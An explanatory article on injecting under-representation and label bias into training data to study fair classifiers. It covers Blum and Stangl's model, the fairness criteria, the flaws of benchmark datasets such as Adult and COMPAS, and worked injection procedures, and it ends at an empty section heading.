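# Injecting under-representation and label bias into training data to study fair classification

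## The Blum and Stangl model of biased training data

Under-representation bias and label bias are two faults in the records of past examples from which machine learning systems learn to make decisions about people. Under-representation bias means that members of a disadvantaged group are missing from the records, and their chance of being missing may depend on how good a candidate they really were. Label bias means that the records include good candidates from the group but list them as bad ones. Researchers in fair classification, the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions treat different groups, often describe both faults with a small mathematical model that Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl published in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019). They also use the model to add a chosen amount of bias to a copy of a dataset, then train a system on that copy to study the effects.

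Researchers inject bias into training data on purpose because real biased records are very hard to study. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its own past applicants. If strong candidates from one group seldom applied, or managers marked them down when they did, the group looks weaker in the files than it is. Nobody can look up the correct answer, because the files are the only account of who was good. Holding back some of the files for testing doesn't help, since the same managers filled those in. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, describe the same problem in medical data. They write that doctors typically cannot observe the true label, and that if the same systematic errors are in the test set, the harm to the model is undetectable. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*,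 recalls a similar problem from consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had refused someone whom the new system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

Researchers can study biased training data by deliberately corrupting a dataset. They treat the original dataset as accurate, set part of it aside for testing, and corrupt only the rest. They then know which labels are wrong, who is missing and how much bias they added. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested a range of fairness methods this way. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, went as far as removing the whole disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping it in the test data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tests an automatic method for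 finding wrong labels, and flips labels in handwritten digits and chest X-rays so that the errors are known in advance. Sharma and colleagues concede that injected bias does not reproduce bias as it occurs in the world.

### Classifiers and their errors

Binary classification sorts cases into two classes. Each person has features x, such as income, qualifications and years of work, and a label y. The label is 1 (positive) if the person has the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan or succeeding in a job, and 0 (negative) otherwise. A classifier h is a rule that predicts y from x, and in practice the prediction often determines whether the person gets the loan or the interview.

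Each person belongs to either the advantaged group A or the disadvantaged group B. Group B makes up a share r of the population. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. For example, if 42 of every 100 loan applicants in group B would repay, group B's base rate is 42%.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. From some stock of permitted rules, the learning algorithm picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data:

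minimise, over h, the number of training records i for which h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

The formula counts every record once, so a group with few records has little influence on which rule is chosen. Petersen and colleagues make the same observation about patients, noting that training favours the majority when optimal rules differ between groups and one rule has to serve everybody. The formula also does not depend on whether yᵢ is correct, so a wrong label affects the choice of rule as much as a correct one.

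The Bayes optimal classifier, h\*, is the most accurate classifier possible on the original data, and it serves as the benchmark for what training could achieve. It can still make errors, because two applicants with identical files can have different outcomes, and no rule based only on the files can get both right.

Overall accuracy doesn't show who bears the errors, so fairness research breaks them down. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier predicts positive. In lending, this is the share of people who would repay a loan that get one. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier predicts positive, which here means the share of people who would default that get a loan.

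### What counts as fair

Most work on injected bias uses three criteria. Demographic parity asks for equal shares of positive predictions:

P(h(x) = 1 | group A) = P(h(x) = 1 | group B)

Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates:

P(h(x) = 1 | y = 1, group A) = P(h(x) = 1 | y = 1, group B)

Equalised odds asks for equal true positive rates and, in addition, equal false positive rates:

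P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0, group A) = P(h(x) = 1 | y = 0, group B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They present equal opportunity as a relaxation of equalised odds for cases where one outcome is desirable. In lending, for example, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group, but it sets no requirement for people who would default.

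The criteria can disagree about the same decisions. Here are the counts for an invented lender with 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 20 |
| … of whom approved | 48 | 16 |
| Would default | 40 | 80 |
| … of whom approved | 4 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of group approved | 52% | 24% |

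Equalised odds holds, and equal opportunity with it. Demographic parity fails badly, 52% against 24%. The gap comes entirely from the base rates, as one can see by writing out the share approved:

share approved = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

With equal base rates, any classifier that satisfies equalised odds satisfies demographic parity too.

The lender could close the gap by approving 28 more applicants from group B who will default, which makes 52 approvals in each group. Equal opportunity still holds, since decisions about the applicants who would repay are unchanged, but equalised odds no longer does, because the false positive rate is now 45% in group B and 10% in group A. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for similar reasons. Demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long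 as the approval rates match, and they note that this can happen unintentionally when there is little or no training data for one of the groups. They also point out that it can forbid a perfect classifier. A lender who made no mistakes with these 200 applicants would approve 60% of group A and 20% of group B, which violates demographic parity. Equalised odds and equal opportunity always allow the perfect classifier.

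The conference version of the paper, which Blum and Stangl published in 2020, adds calibration as a fourth criterion. A yes-or-no classifier is calibrated if the rate of positive outcomes is the same in both groups among the people it approves, and also the same in both groups among the people it refuses. The lender in the table fails this criterion because 48 of the 52 people approved in group A repay (92%), compared with 16 of 24 in group B (67%).

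Three of these criteria, all but demographic parity, refer to the true label y. Checking them requires y, but a learner working from biased records has only the recorded label.

A mitigation method is a procedure meant to make a classifier fairer, and such methods differ in where they step in:

- Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving some records more weight or altering some labels.
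- In-processing changes the training itself, for instance by permitting only classifiers that meet a fairness criterion.
- Post-processing leaves the trained classifier alone and adjusts its outputs, for instance by moving the score a person needs for approval.

These categories are standard, and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives similar examples. In-processing is the most popular. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found it in 212 of 341 publications, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing. Some publications used more than one kind.

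### How true labels arise

In Blum and Stangl's model of the population before any bias is introduced, a person belongs to group B with probability r and to group A otherwise. Each group has its own best classifier, so h\* is a pair of rules, one for A and one for B. Blum and Stangl allow the rules to differ because if group A's rule were also best for group B, one could learn it from group A's clean data and discard group B's, so the bias would not matter. Using a separate rule for each group requires knowing each person's group, so they assume that the features either include group membership or are rich enough to reveal it.

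The true label then follows h\* except for random disagreement at rate δ:

y = h\*(x) with probability 1 − δ, and the opposite label with probability δ

Blum and Stangl write η for this rate. Disagreement occurs independently for each person, at the same rate whether or not h\* classifies them as promising. It represents everything about a person's prospects that is not in the file.

Blum and Stangl took this set-up from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which studies a learner whose teacher reverses each label independently with some probability below one half. Its running example is a trainee customs official learning to spot smugglers from searches that sometimes miss contraband or find someone else's on an innocent traveller. The mathematics is the same in both papers, but the interpretation differs. Angluin and Laird treat the reversed labels as mistakes and the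 rule as correct, whereas Blum and Stangl treat the reversed labels as the truth and h\* as only the best guess anyone can make from the features. An applicant with a weak file who would in fact have repaid is therefore a positive case, whatever h\* predicts.

A short calculation from Angluin and Laird shows why h\* is nonetheless the classifier to aim for. Take some other classifier that differs from h\* on a share d of the population. Where the two differ, the other classifier is wrong whenever h\* is right, which happens with probability 1 − δ. Where they agree, it is wrong with probability δ. Its total error rate is therefore

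d(1 − δ) + (1 − d)δ = δ + d(1 − 2δ)

As long as δ is below one half, the error rate grows with d and is lowest at d = 0, which is h\* itself. With δ = 0.1, a classifier that disagrees with h\* on a fifth of the population has an error rate of 26%, compared with 10% for h\*. Ordinary training therefore finds h\* despite the randomness, given enough clean data. At δ = ½ the labels carry no information about h\*, so no method can learn it from them.

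The strongest assumption is that the two groups are alike in the ways that matter for the criteria. Blum and Stangl assume that h\* predicts positive for the same share p of each group, and that δ is the same in each. The base rate is then the same too:

base rate = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

If p = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, then h\* predicts positive for 400 of every 1,000 people in either group, and 360 of those are truly positive. Of the 600 for whom it predicts negative, 60 are truly positive. The base rate is therefore 420/1,000, or 42%. In both groups, h\* has a true positive rate of 360/420, about 86%, and a false positive rate of 40/580, about 7%. It meets all three criteria, and calibration, before any bias is injected.

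Blum and Stangl explain that they assume equal base rates across groups to avoid a conflict established by earlier theorems, which showed that high accuracy and certain fairness criteria cannot all be achieved together when base rates differ. They grant that the assumption may not be realistic everywhere, but support it with the example of policing, where some alleged crimes occur at similar rates across groups but lead to arrests at different rates.

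### How bias enters

Group A's data stays as it is. Group B's passes through two steps, which three parameters govern.

In the deletion step, each truly positive member of group B stays in the data with probability β_pos, and each truly negative member stays with probability β_neg. In the relabelling step, each remaining positive member of group B is relabelled as negative with probability ν. Negative labels do not change.

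A low β_pos means that many good candidates from group B are missing from the data. Blum and Stangl suggest that they may stay away for cultural reasons or because they have better options elsewhere. For example, strong graduates from group B who have heard that a firm treats people like them badly might apply to its competitor. A low β_neg means that many weak candidates from group B are missing, so the group looks better in the data than it is. This could happen in a town where members of group B with poor credit never ask for a loan. If β_pos and β_neg are equal, the group shrinks but its base rate stays the same. This is random under-representation, as in a survey that reached fewer people in one neighbourhood. Ceccon and colleagues inject under-representation in this form, with one retention rate for the whole disadvantaged group.

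ν stands for the prejudiced rater. Blum and Stangl's example is a system for scoring CVs that learns from the scores a biased hiring manager or committee gave in the past, and they cite field experiments in which employers treated otherwise comparable CVs differently depending on the name at the top. The rater needn't be a person with a grudge, or a person at all. Ceccon and colleagues list crime data skewed by where police patrol, and medical records in which poorer care has left illness undiagnosed. Petersen and colleagues recall a commercial algorithm that used past health-care spending to stand for health-care need, and so underrated patients who had less access to care.

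The order of the steps matters because β_pos and β_neg refer to true labels. For example, if group B has 100 truly positive members, with β_pos = 0.5, β_neg = 1 and ν = 0.2, deletion leaves 50 of them and relabelling turns 10 of those negative. Relabelling first and then deleting by recorded label would turn 20 people negative, and all 20 would remain in the data because β_neg is 1. Both orders leave 40 recorded positives, but the reversed order leaves twice as many mislabelled people.

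Writing b for the true base rate, the base rate that shows up in group B's records is

bβ_pos(1 − ν) / (bβ_pos + (1 − b)β_neg)

With b = 0.42 and the same parameters as before, this comes to 0.168/0.79, or about 21%. The two groups are identical by construction, but someone comparing them in these records would see 42% against 21% and might well conclude that group B was half as creditworthy.

The model also relies on the assumption that, given a person's true label, neither deletion nor relabelling depends on the features. A brilliant applicant from group B and a barely qualified one are equally likely to be deleted, and equally likely to be marked down. Real raters presumably find it easier to mark down the barely qualified applicant. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data, which excludes problems caused only by having few examples of group B. Both choices separate the effect of wrong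 data from the effect of scarce data.

Both δ and ν are rates at which labels are reversed at random. Reversals at rate δ occur in both groups and in both directions, and they are part of the true labels. Reversals at rate ν are errors that occur in only one group and one direction. This difference matters for learning because, as Petersen and colleagues note, a classifier trained on labels with completely random errors may still learn the correct boundary between classes, while systematic errors move the boundary unless someone corrects for them.

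### Where the idea came from

Blum and Stangl cite a model of hiring as their direct motivation. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) describe a committee choosing a few finalists from a large pool of applicants. Each applicant has a hidden number representing their potential, drawn from the same distribution for the majority and minority groups. In this distribution, a few people have far more potential than the rest. The committee estimates majority applicants' potential correctly but divides minority applicants' potential by a constant greater than 1, then picks the applicants with the highest estimates.

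Kleinberg and Raghavan study the Rooney Rule, which requires an employer to interview at least one minority candidate. The National Football League adopted it in 2002 for head-coach searches. Suppose a hiring committee halves minority applicants' scores, and the last finalist on its list has potential 6. A minority applicant with potential 10 looks like a 5 and is left out, so replacing the last finalist with that applicant gains 4. If the best minority applicant has potential 5, the replacement loses 1. The committee can't tell which case it is in, so the rule has to be judged by its average effect. For two finalists and a large pool, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the rule raises the expected quality of the finalists exactly when the committee's bias exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the relative size of the minority pool and on how steeply the distribution of talent falls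 off.

Blum and Stangl's model draws on an assumption and a finding from Kleinberg and Raghavan. The assumption is that the groups are truly alike and only their evaluation differs, which Kleinberg and Raghavan defend as the first case anyone should understand. The finding is that a rule adopted for fairness can leave the employer better off by the employer's own measure. The model does not include the Rooney Rule itself, which reserves a place on a shortlist. Blum and Stangl remark that the rule does not translate directly to learning a classifier.

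The deletion half of the model resembles the selective labels problem, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so the known outcomes come from a group that judges selected. The same problem arises in lending with D'Amour's refused borrowers. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that the problem was known in medicine decades earlier as verification bias: doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, which makes estimates of how well a diagnosis works less accurate. Blum and Stangl call their own filtering similar in effect, but it is cruder. A judge decides based on what the judge can see, whereas β_pos and β_neg filter people directly by their true label. Their filtering also removes the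 person from the data entirely, while a jailed defendant's record remains.

For the relabelling part of their model, Blum and Stangl cite 2019 work by Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum on learning from a biased labeller. That work did not cover wrong labels in a group that also appears in the data at the wrong rate.

### Can a fairness constraint make a classifier more accurate?

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) describes a general belief in the field that fairness reduces accuracy. The argument for this belief is that empirical risk minimisation picks the most accurate rule available, and a fairness constraint excludes some of the rules. The best remaining rule can therefore be at most as accurate as the one picked without the constraint.

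Blum and Stangl noticed that the argument is about accuracy on the training data. If that data is wrong, the rule with the fewest errors on it may be a poor one for the true population. For example, enough deletion or relabelling can make rejecting everyone in group B look like the best rule. A constraint that rules out such a classifier lowers accuracy on the corrupted records but could raise it on the true population. So they set aside the debate over whether these criteria capture what fairness means and asked whether a constraint can improve accuracy on the true population. In a talk titled *On learning in the presence of biased data and strategic behavior*, Blum (2020) called it a "win-win" when a constraint can do this.

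Blum and Stangl count a result as recovery only if training on the biased data produces h\*, the same classifier that clean data would have given. The learner must also check the fairness constraint on the biased data. Equal opportunity, for instance, then requires equal true positive rates among the people recorded as positive, after some of group B's positives have been removed and others relabeled as negative. They proved that the equal opportunity constraint recovers h\* under stated conditions on r, δ and the three bias parameters, and that demographic parity does not.

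## Choosing the data to treat as the truth

Every injection study has to treat some dataset as correct, and any errors already in that dataset also end up in the test set. Researchers can know the truth about people they invent, but invented people may not behave like real ones. Data on real people avoids that problem, but researchers can't be sure it is correct.

### Simulated people

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, describe a software library for running injection experiments. An experiment in the sandbox has six stages:

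1. Choose the data: the user's own, a standard benchmark, or an artificial dataset that the tool generates.
2. Inject bias. The user can combine several kinds and aim them narrowly, for instance by deleting only the positive members of one group.
3. Choose the type of model to train.
4. Apply a mitigation method, from a choice of four.
5. Choose the measures of accuracy and fairness.
6. Plot the results over a range of bias levels.

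The tool treats the data the user picks at the first stage as unbiased, so Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using synthetic data unless the user understands a real dataset's biases in depth. They say that someone who knows which bias a real dataset contains might learn something by adding more of it, but only if the added bias affects the model in the same way as the existing bias. They leave the question of whether it does to future work.

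Their own artificial data shows the advantage of inventing people. Each person has three features, which are random numbers centred on zero, and h\* is a pair of short formulas:

group A: positive if −0.7x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5x₃ > 0

group B: positive if 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ > 0

Someone with x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere is a positive case in group B and a negative one in group A. Each formula accepts about half of its group, so the base rates match, as Blum and Stangl's model requires. The tool then reverses each label with probability δ = 0.4, so even h\* matches the labels only 60% of the time. Because h\* is known exactly, which is not true of any real dataset, Akpinar and colleagues can compare any trained model with it person by person. They used this to test Blum and Stangl's theorem on samples of limited size.

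Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, offer a generator with a separate setting for each kind of bias. Every artificial person has some resources R, such as salary or talent, and a secondary attribute Q, such as the part of town they live in. Let G be 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. Leaving out the equation for Q, the generator works like this:

R = random draw − k₁G

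S = w₁R − w₂Q − k₂G + noise

true label = 1 if S is above a cut-off

recorded label = 1 if S − k₃G + noise is above the same cut-off

The penalties k₁ and k₂ make group B actually worse off, which Baumann and colleagues call historical bias. The penalty k₃ affects only the record, which they call measurement bias. The difference can be hard to see in the finished data. In their example, one group of college applicants has lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. The scores may be accurate because past unfairness has left that group with weaker skills, or the skills may be equal and the test may measure them badly. Anyone using the generator has to decide which explanation to assume, and therefore what to treat as the truth.

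The generator's biases also work differently from Blum and Stangl's. Noise aside, k₃ lowers every score in group B by the same amount, so it flips the labels of people just above the cut-off but not those of the strongest candidates, whereas ν affects both equally. The generator's under-representation setting selects members of group B with low resources, while β_pos and β_neg select by the true label. Baumann and colleagues describe theirs as one of many possible formalisations. Most of its relationships are linear, and it models bias as a shift in a group's average, although they note that real bias could also change the variation within a group.

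Synthetic data can start from unequal groups. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulate a population applying for loans over 10,000 time steps. Members of group A start with wealth between 50 and 89 and have a job with probability 0.9, while members of group B start with wealth between 30 and 59 and have a job with probability 0.7. People with enough trust, which depends partly on wealth, can join a network and exchange money, so advantages build up. Applicants whose qualification score passes a threshold get the loan, but the simulator reverses 5% of the labels to make the data harder to predict.

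Two settings add further bias. One is group A's share of the population, which ranges from 50% to 80%. The other raises group A's scores and lowers group B's by the same percentage, up to 60%. At 40%, if an applicant from each group deserves a score of 50, the one in group A gets 70 and the one in group B gets 30. Four values of each setting make 16 scenarios. Inácio and colleagues accurately describe the one with equal group sizes and unchanged scores as having no explicit bias, but its average starting wealth is still 69.5 in group A and 44.5 in group B, so it would be poorly suited to testing a theorem about identical groups.

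The usual criticism of simulated data is that it favors its designer's own method. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, points out that people who design a mitigation method have a theory of how discrimination arises. If they build the same theory into their test data, the method will look better than it is. This is a serious problem when ranking mitigation methods. It matters less when checking a theorem, where the data should match the theorem's assumptions exactly.

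### The standard benchmarks

Most researchers use real data, and mostly the same three datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit across 558 fairness papers published between 2014 and mid-2021. The same three were still the most used in the papers sampled by *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) takes all six of its test tasks from them. Ceccon and colleagues injected bias into all three, among other datasets, and called the untouched test sets unbiased.

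Adult describes 48,842 people from a 1994 US survey and is used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records back to their source and found that this cut-off is at the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th for women, so the large majority of women in the data have the negative label. A standard model is therefore 92.7% accurate on women and 85% accurate overall, whereas models are usually less accurate on disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues varied the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000, the fairness gaps and the apparent success of three mitigation methods also changed. Their replacement, folktables, uses much larger and more recent census surveys and includes other tasks, such as predicting employment.

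COMPAS has worse problems for this purpose. The news organisation ProPublica compiled it to audit a tool that scores defendants in Broward County, Florida, on their risk of reoffending. The favourable label means that the defendant did not reoffend within two years. But as Fabris and colleagues explain, the records show who was arrested again, which depends on where the police patrol. Someone arrested for a crime they did not commit wrongly gets the unfavourable label, and someone from a lightly policed area who reoffends unnoticed wrongly gets the favourable one. If the second error happens mostly in group A, it affects the data that Blum and Stangl assume to be clean in their model.

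ProPublica also made a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it applied a two-year cut-off to defendants who had not reoffended but not to those who had, so the files contain too many reoffenders. In Blum and Stangl's terms, ProPublica had already deleted positives, here defendants who did not reoffend, before any researcher injected bias.

Critics led by Michelle Bao advised against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their objections and accepts them, but still reports COMPAS results so that readers can compare them with those in an earlier paper. Comparisons like this probably keep flawed benchmarks in use.

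German Credit covers people who received loans from a regional bank between 1973 and 1975, so the bank's selection had filtered the sample. Its compilers also added extra bad debts to even out the classes. Many papers use it to compare men and women, but an applicant's sex can't be recovered because one code in the file covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. Ceccon and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing age groups. Even so, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its benchmarks, which include Adult and COMPAS, need no additional cleaning.

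### Hidden bias and unequal base rates

Existing label errors distort an injection study in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose a benchmark already records a share ν₀ of group B's truly positive members as negative. A researcher who does not know this flips a share ν of the recorded positives. A truly positive person keeps the correct label only if both steps miss them, so the real flip rate is

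1 − (1 − ν₀)(1 − ν)

If group B has 100 truly positive members and ν₀ is 0.2, the benchmark labels 80 of them positive. Injecting ν = 0.3 flips 24 of those and leaves 56. The researcher reports label bias of 30%, but the true figure is 44%. With no injection it is 20%, so even the supposedly clean model at the start of the graph was trained on biased labels. The test labels are biased in the same way, so a model that correctly approved all 100 people would be scored as having 20 false positives.

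Nobody can measure ν₀ directly from the data, but the base rates show how large it could be. The table uses the base rates that Ceccon and colleagues report for four datasets. The last column gives the hidden flip rate that would explain the whole gap if the two groups' true base rates were equal. It is calculated as 1 − (group B's rate / group A's rate).

| Dataset | Group A | Group B | Base rate, A | Base rate, B | Flip rate that would explain the gap |
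|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | men | women | 31% | 11% | 64% |
| COMPAS | white | Black | 61% | 48% | 22% |
| German Credit | over 25 | 25 or under | 73% | 58% | 21% |
| Folktables (employment) | white | other | 57% | 50% | 11% |

For COMPAS, a hidden flip rate below 22% is conceivable. For Adult, a flip rate of 64% would mean that almost two thirds of the women earning over $50,000 appear in the survey as earning less. People do under-report income in surveys, but surely not on that scale. Most of Adult's gap must be real, with far fewer women than men earning that much in 1994. One can call that unjust and still accept that the labels correctly record who earned what.

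A real gap in base rates is also a problem because Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes they are equal. Suppose that Adult fitted their model in every other respect, with δ = 0.05 in both groups. To produce the observed base rates, h\* would have to predict positive for about 292 of every 1,000 men and 71 of every 1,000 women. It would then correctly identify 277 of the 312 men who are truly positive and 67 of the 114 women, for true positive rates of 89% and 59%. So h\* would violate equal opportunity even before any bias was injected, and a learner that has to satisfy the constraint could not return h\*, however much data it got. An experiment on Adult can still show how a mitigation method behaves on that dataset, but it does not test the theorem.

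A gap between the groups in a benchmark is therefore a problem whether it comes from hidden bias, which makes the test set wrong, or is real, which means the theorem does not apply. The gap could also be partly bias and partly real.

### Real data with little disparity

One option is to find real data in which the groups hardly differ. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, found one such dataset when they searched a catalogue of over 200 fairness datasets for a European replacement for the usual three. The data had to be open, no more than 25 years old and about people, with an outcome that is good or bad for the person. Only Student Performance, which covers pupils at two Portuguese schools, met every condition. It showed little or no bias by sex, which they thought made it much less interesting for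 fairness research.

Datasets with very small gaps between groups are well suited to injecting bias. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, start from what they call a fair world, in which the sample is representative and everyone has the label they deserve. They use datasets with very small gaps to represent this world, then add bias. Besides Student Performance, they use records of two online courses from the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD), one in a technical subject and one in social science. The positive label means passing the course. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' base rates. Where there is a gap, male students have the lower rate.

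| Dataset | Students | Group B | Group B's share | Positive labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | boys | 40.9% | 84.6% | 5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | boys | 50% | 81.2% | 0 |
| OULAD, technical | 7,040 | men | 81.7% | 48.2% | 2.5 points |
| OULAD, social science | 7,632 | men | 11.6% | 48.7% | 2.6 points |

The two OULAD courses are useful together because their base rates are almost the same, but the disadvantaged group is a large majority in one and a small minority in the other. The Student dataset is small by comparison. Its figures imply that only about 50 boys failed, so any estimate of the boys' false positive rate depends on those 50. StudentBalanced is a slightly odd choice of truth, since Legast and colleagues reached equality by randomly removing girls who had passed, which injected some under-representation into group A.

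Equal base rates do not prove that labels are correct. In the chest X-ray data that Ceccon and colleagues use, 41% of men and 40% of women have a recorded illness. If doctors miss illness more often in women, these similar rates hide a real difference. Biased selection of the sample can also hide a gap that exists in the full population, according to a theoretical result that Legast and colleagues cite.

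They reply that the original data need not be perfectly fair, because the experiment compares those data with a distorted version of them. That seems right for measuring what an injected bias does to a model. The argument gives less support to a claim that a mitigation method made the model fair, since fairness here means agreement with the exam results and course records that the study began with.

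### Data with two sets of labels

In all of these datasets, a formula decides which people the injected bias affects. Lenders objects that real prejudice also depends on what else people know about a person, which random flipping ignores. Lenders and Toon Calders therefore collected incorrect labels made by people. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) briefly describes the result, and *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) gives the full account.

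They began with 856 records from the same Portuguese school data, half for boys and half for girls, and took the actual exam result as the fair label. Their main argument is that every student, unlike someone refused a loan, had the chance to show what they could do. They add that teachers mark exams by fixed rules and that similar shares of girls (84%) and boys (81%) passed. They concede that some families can pay for private lessons, but they set that kind of inequality aside.

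Each volunteer then saw eight student profiles, each with eight attributes and a first name that indicated the student's sex. The volunteers ranked the eight students by expected performance and guessed their grades. Some first saw material that made boys look bad, such as two sample profiles of boys with low grades beside one of a girl with a high grade. The bias therefore comes from people, but the experimenters encouraged part of it.

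To turn the rankings into labels, Lenders and Calders marked the bottom two students in each set of eight as failing and the top two as passing. The middle four kept their real results. Among students who had really passed, this method marked 105 of the 346 boys (30%) and 54 of the 361 girls (15%) as failing. With the guessed grades instead of the rankings, the figures were 23% and 12%.

These errors look different from Blum and Stangl's label bias. They affect both groups and run in both directions. Under the ranking method, for example, 17 of the 67 girls who failed were marked as passing. The errors also follow stereotypes. Of the 159 students wrongly marked as failing, 94 studied for less than two hours a week. Among the heaviest drinkers, girls were marked down slightly more often than boys. Boys were marked down more often overall partly because such groups contained more boys.

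Some of the errors have nothing to do with prejudice. Marking two students in every eight as failing produces 214 fails, but only 149 students really failed, so at least 65 who passed had to be marked as failing, however well the volunteers ranked them. The girls' 15% is a rough guide to how much error comes from the method and from ignorance, so the difference between boys and girls is better evidence of bias than the boys' 30% alone.

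The dataset is small, and its raters were volunteers from social media and survey exchanges who had never met the students. It is still the best-known case in which the wrong labels came from people rather than a formula and the researchers kept the right ones. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing mitigation methods, includes it alongside folktables, but according to Legast and colleagues, most of the ABCFair experiments use traditional data because datasets with two sets of labels are scarce. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses it to test a method in which the researcher specifies a model of the bias. The method fell further short of a model trained on the fair labels than it had on artificial data, probably because the volunteers' guesses contained other biases that the researcher's model left out.

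## How to inject the bias, step by step

Once the original data is chosen, a short program can inject the bias. The steps below follow Blum and Stangl's model and run in a loop like the one Sharma and colleagues published as pseudocode.

1. Split the original data into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of groups and labels in each. Set the test set aside untouched.
2. Copy the label column. One copy stays as the true label and the other becomes the recorded label.
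3. Keep each truly positive member of group B in the training set with probability β_pos, and each truly negative member with probability β_neg. Leave group A alone.
4. Change the recorded label of each remaining truly positive member of group B to negative with probability ν.
5. Decide whether to corrupt the validation set as well. If so, apply steps 3 and 4 to it.
6. Train each classifier on the features and the recorded labels, and score it on the test set.
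7. Go back to step 3 for the next combination of β_pos, β_neg and ν. After the last one, repeat the whole loop with a new random seed.

Sharma and colleagues give β_pos and β_neg ten values each, from 0.1 to 1, and try every pair. They inject label bias separately, at ten levels of ν from 0 to 0.9. That makes 110 settings, each repeated five times, for a total of 550 training runs for each method on each dataset. They never combine deletion with flipping, so their results can't show how the two interact. A full grid over all three parameters would take 5,000 runs.

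Their program also deletes a fixed proportion of people and flips a fixed proportion of labels, instead of deciding at random for each person separately, as in the model. The difference hardly matters in a large group. If 1,000 people each have an even chance of staying, about 500 will, give or take 16. But if 50 people each stay with probability 0.1, some runs will keep two and others eight, which is enough to make the results vary. Fixed proportions remove this source of variation.

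### A worked example

Suppose the training set contains 10,000 people, a quarter of them in group B, with a base rate of 40% in both groups. Group B then has 1,000 positive members and 1,500 negative ones. With β_pos = 0.5, β_neg = 1 and ν = 0.2, its expected counts are:

| Group B's records | Positive | Negative | Wrongly negative | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 40% |
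| After deletion | 500 | 1,500 | 0 | 25% |
| After flipping | 400 | 1,600 | 100 | 20% |

Group A still has 7,500 people, so the training set now has 9,500 and group B's share has fallen from 25% to about 21%.

Now suppose the program flips labels first and then deletes people according to the recorded label:

| Group B's records | Positive | Negative | Wrongly negative | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
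| Original | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 40% |
| After flipping | 800 | 1,700 | 200 | 32% |
| After deletion | 400 | 1,700 | 200 | 19% |

Reversing the order doubles the number of wrong labels, as in the smaller example given with the model. The mistake is easy to miss because the base rates differ by only one point.

The deletion step goes wrong if it uses the flipped labels instead of the true ones. A program that flips first but deletes by the true label still ends with 400 positives and 1,600 negatives, because it deletes half of the 200 mislabelled people along with half of the other 800. Step 2 saves a copy of the true labels so that the deletion step can use them.

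The faulty dataset is also one that the correct procedure could have produced with other settings. Of the 1,000 truly positive members, 600 remain and 200 of those have the wrong label, which corresponds to β_pos = 0.6 and ν = 1/3. In general, flipping first and deleting by recorded label gives the same result as the correct procedure with

β_pos′ = (1 − ν)β_pos + νβ_neg

ν′ = νβ_neg / β_pos′

A researcher who made this mistake would report 20% label bias when the real figure was 33%. If β_pos and β_neg are equal, the formulas return the original values, so the order doesn't matter when under-representation is random.

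The final base rate does not identify the injection either, because different injections can produce the same gap between the groups. Deletion alone, with β_pos = 0.375, would also bring group B to 20%, leaving 375 positives, 1,500 negatives and no wrong labels. Flipping alone, with ν = 0.5, would do the same, leaving 500 positives and 2,000 negatives, with 500 of the negatives wrongly labeled.

### Other ways to delete people

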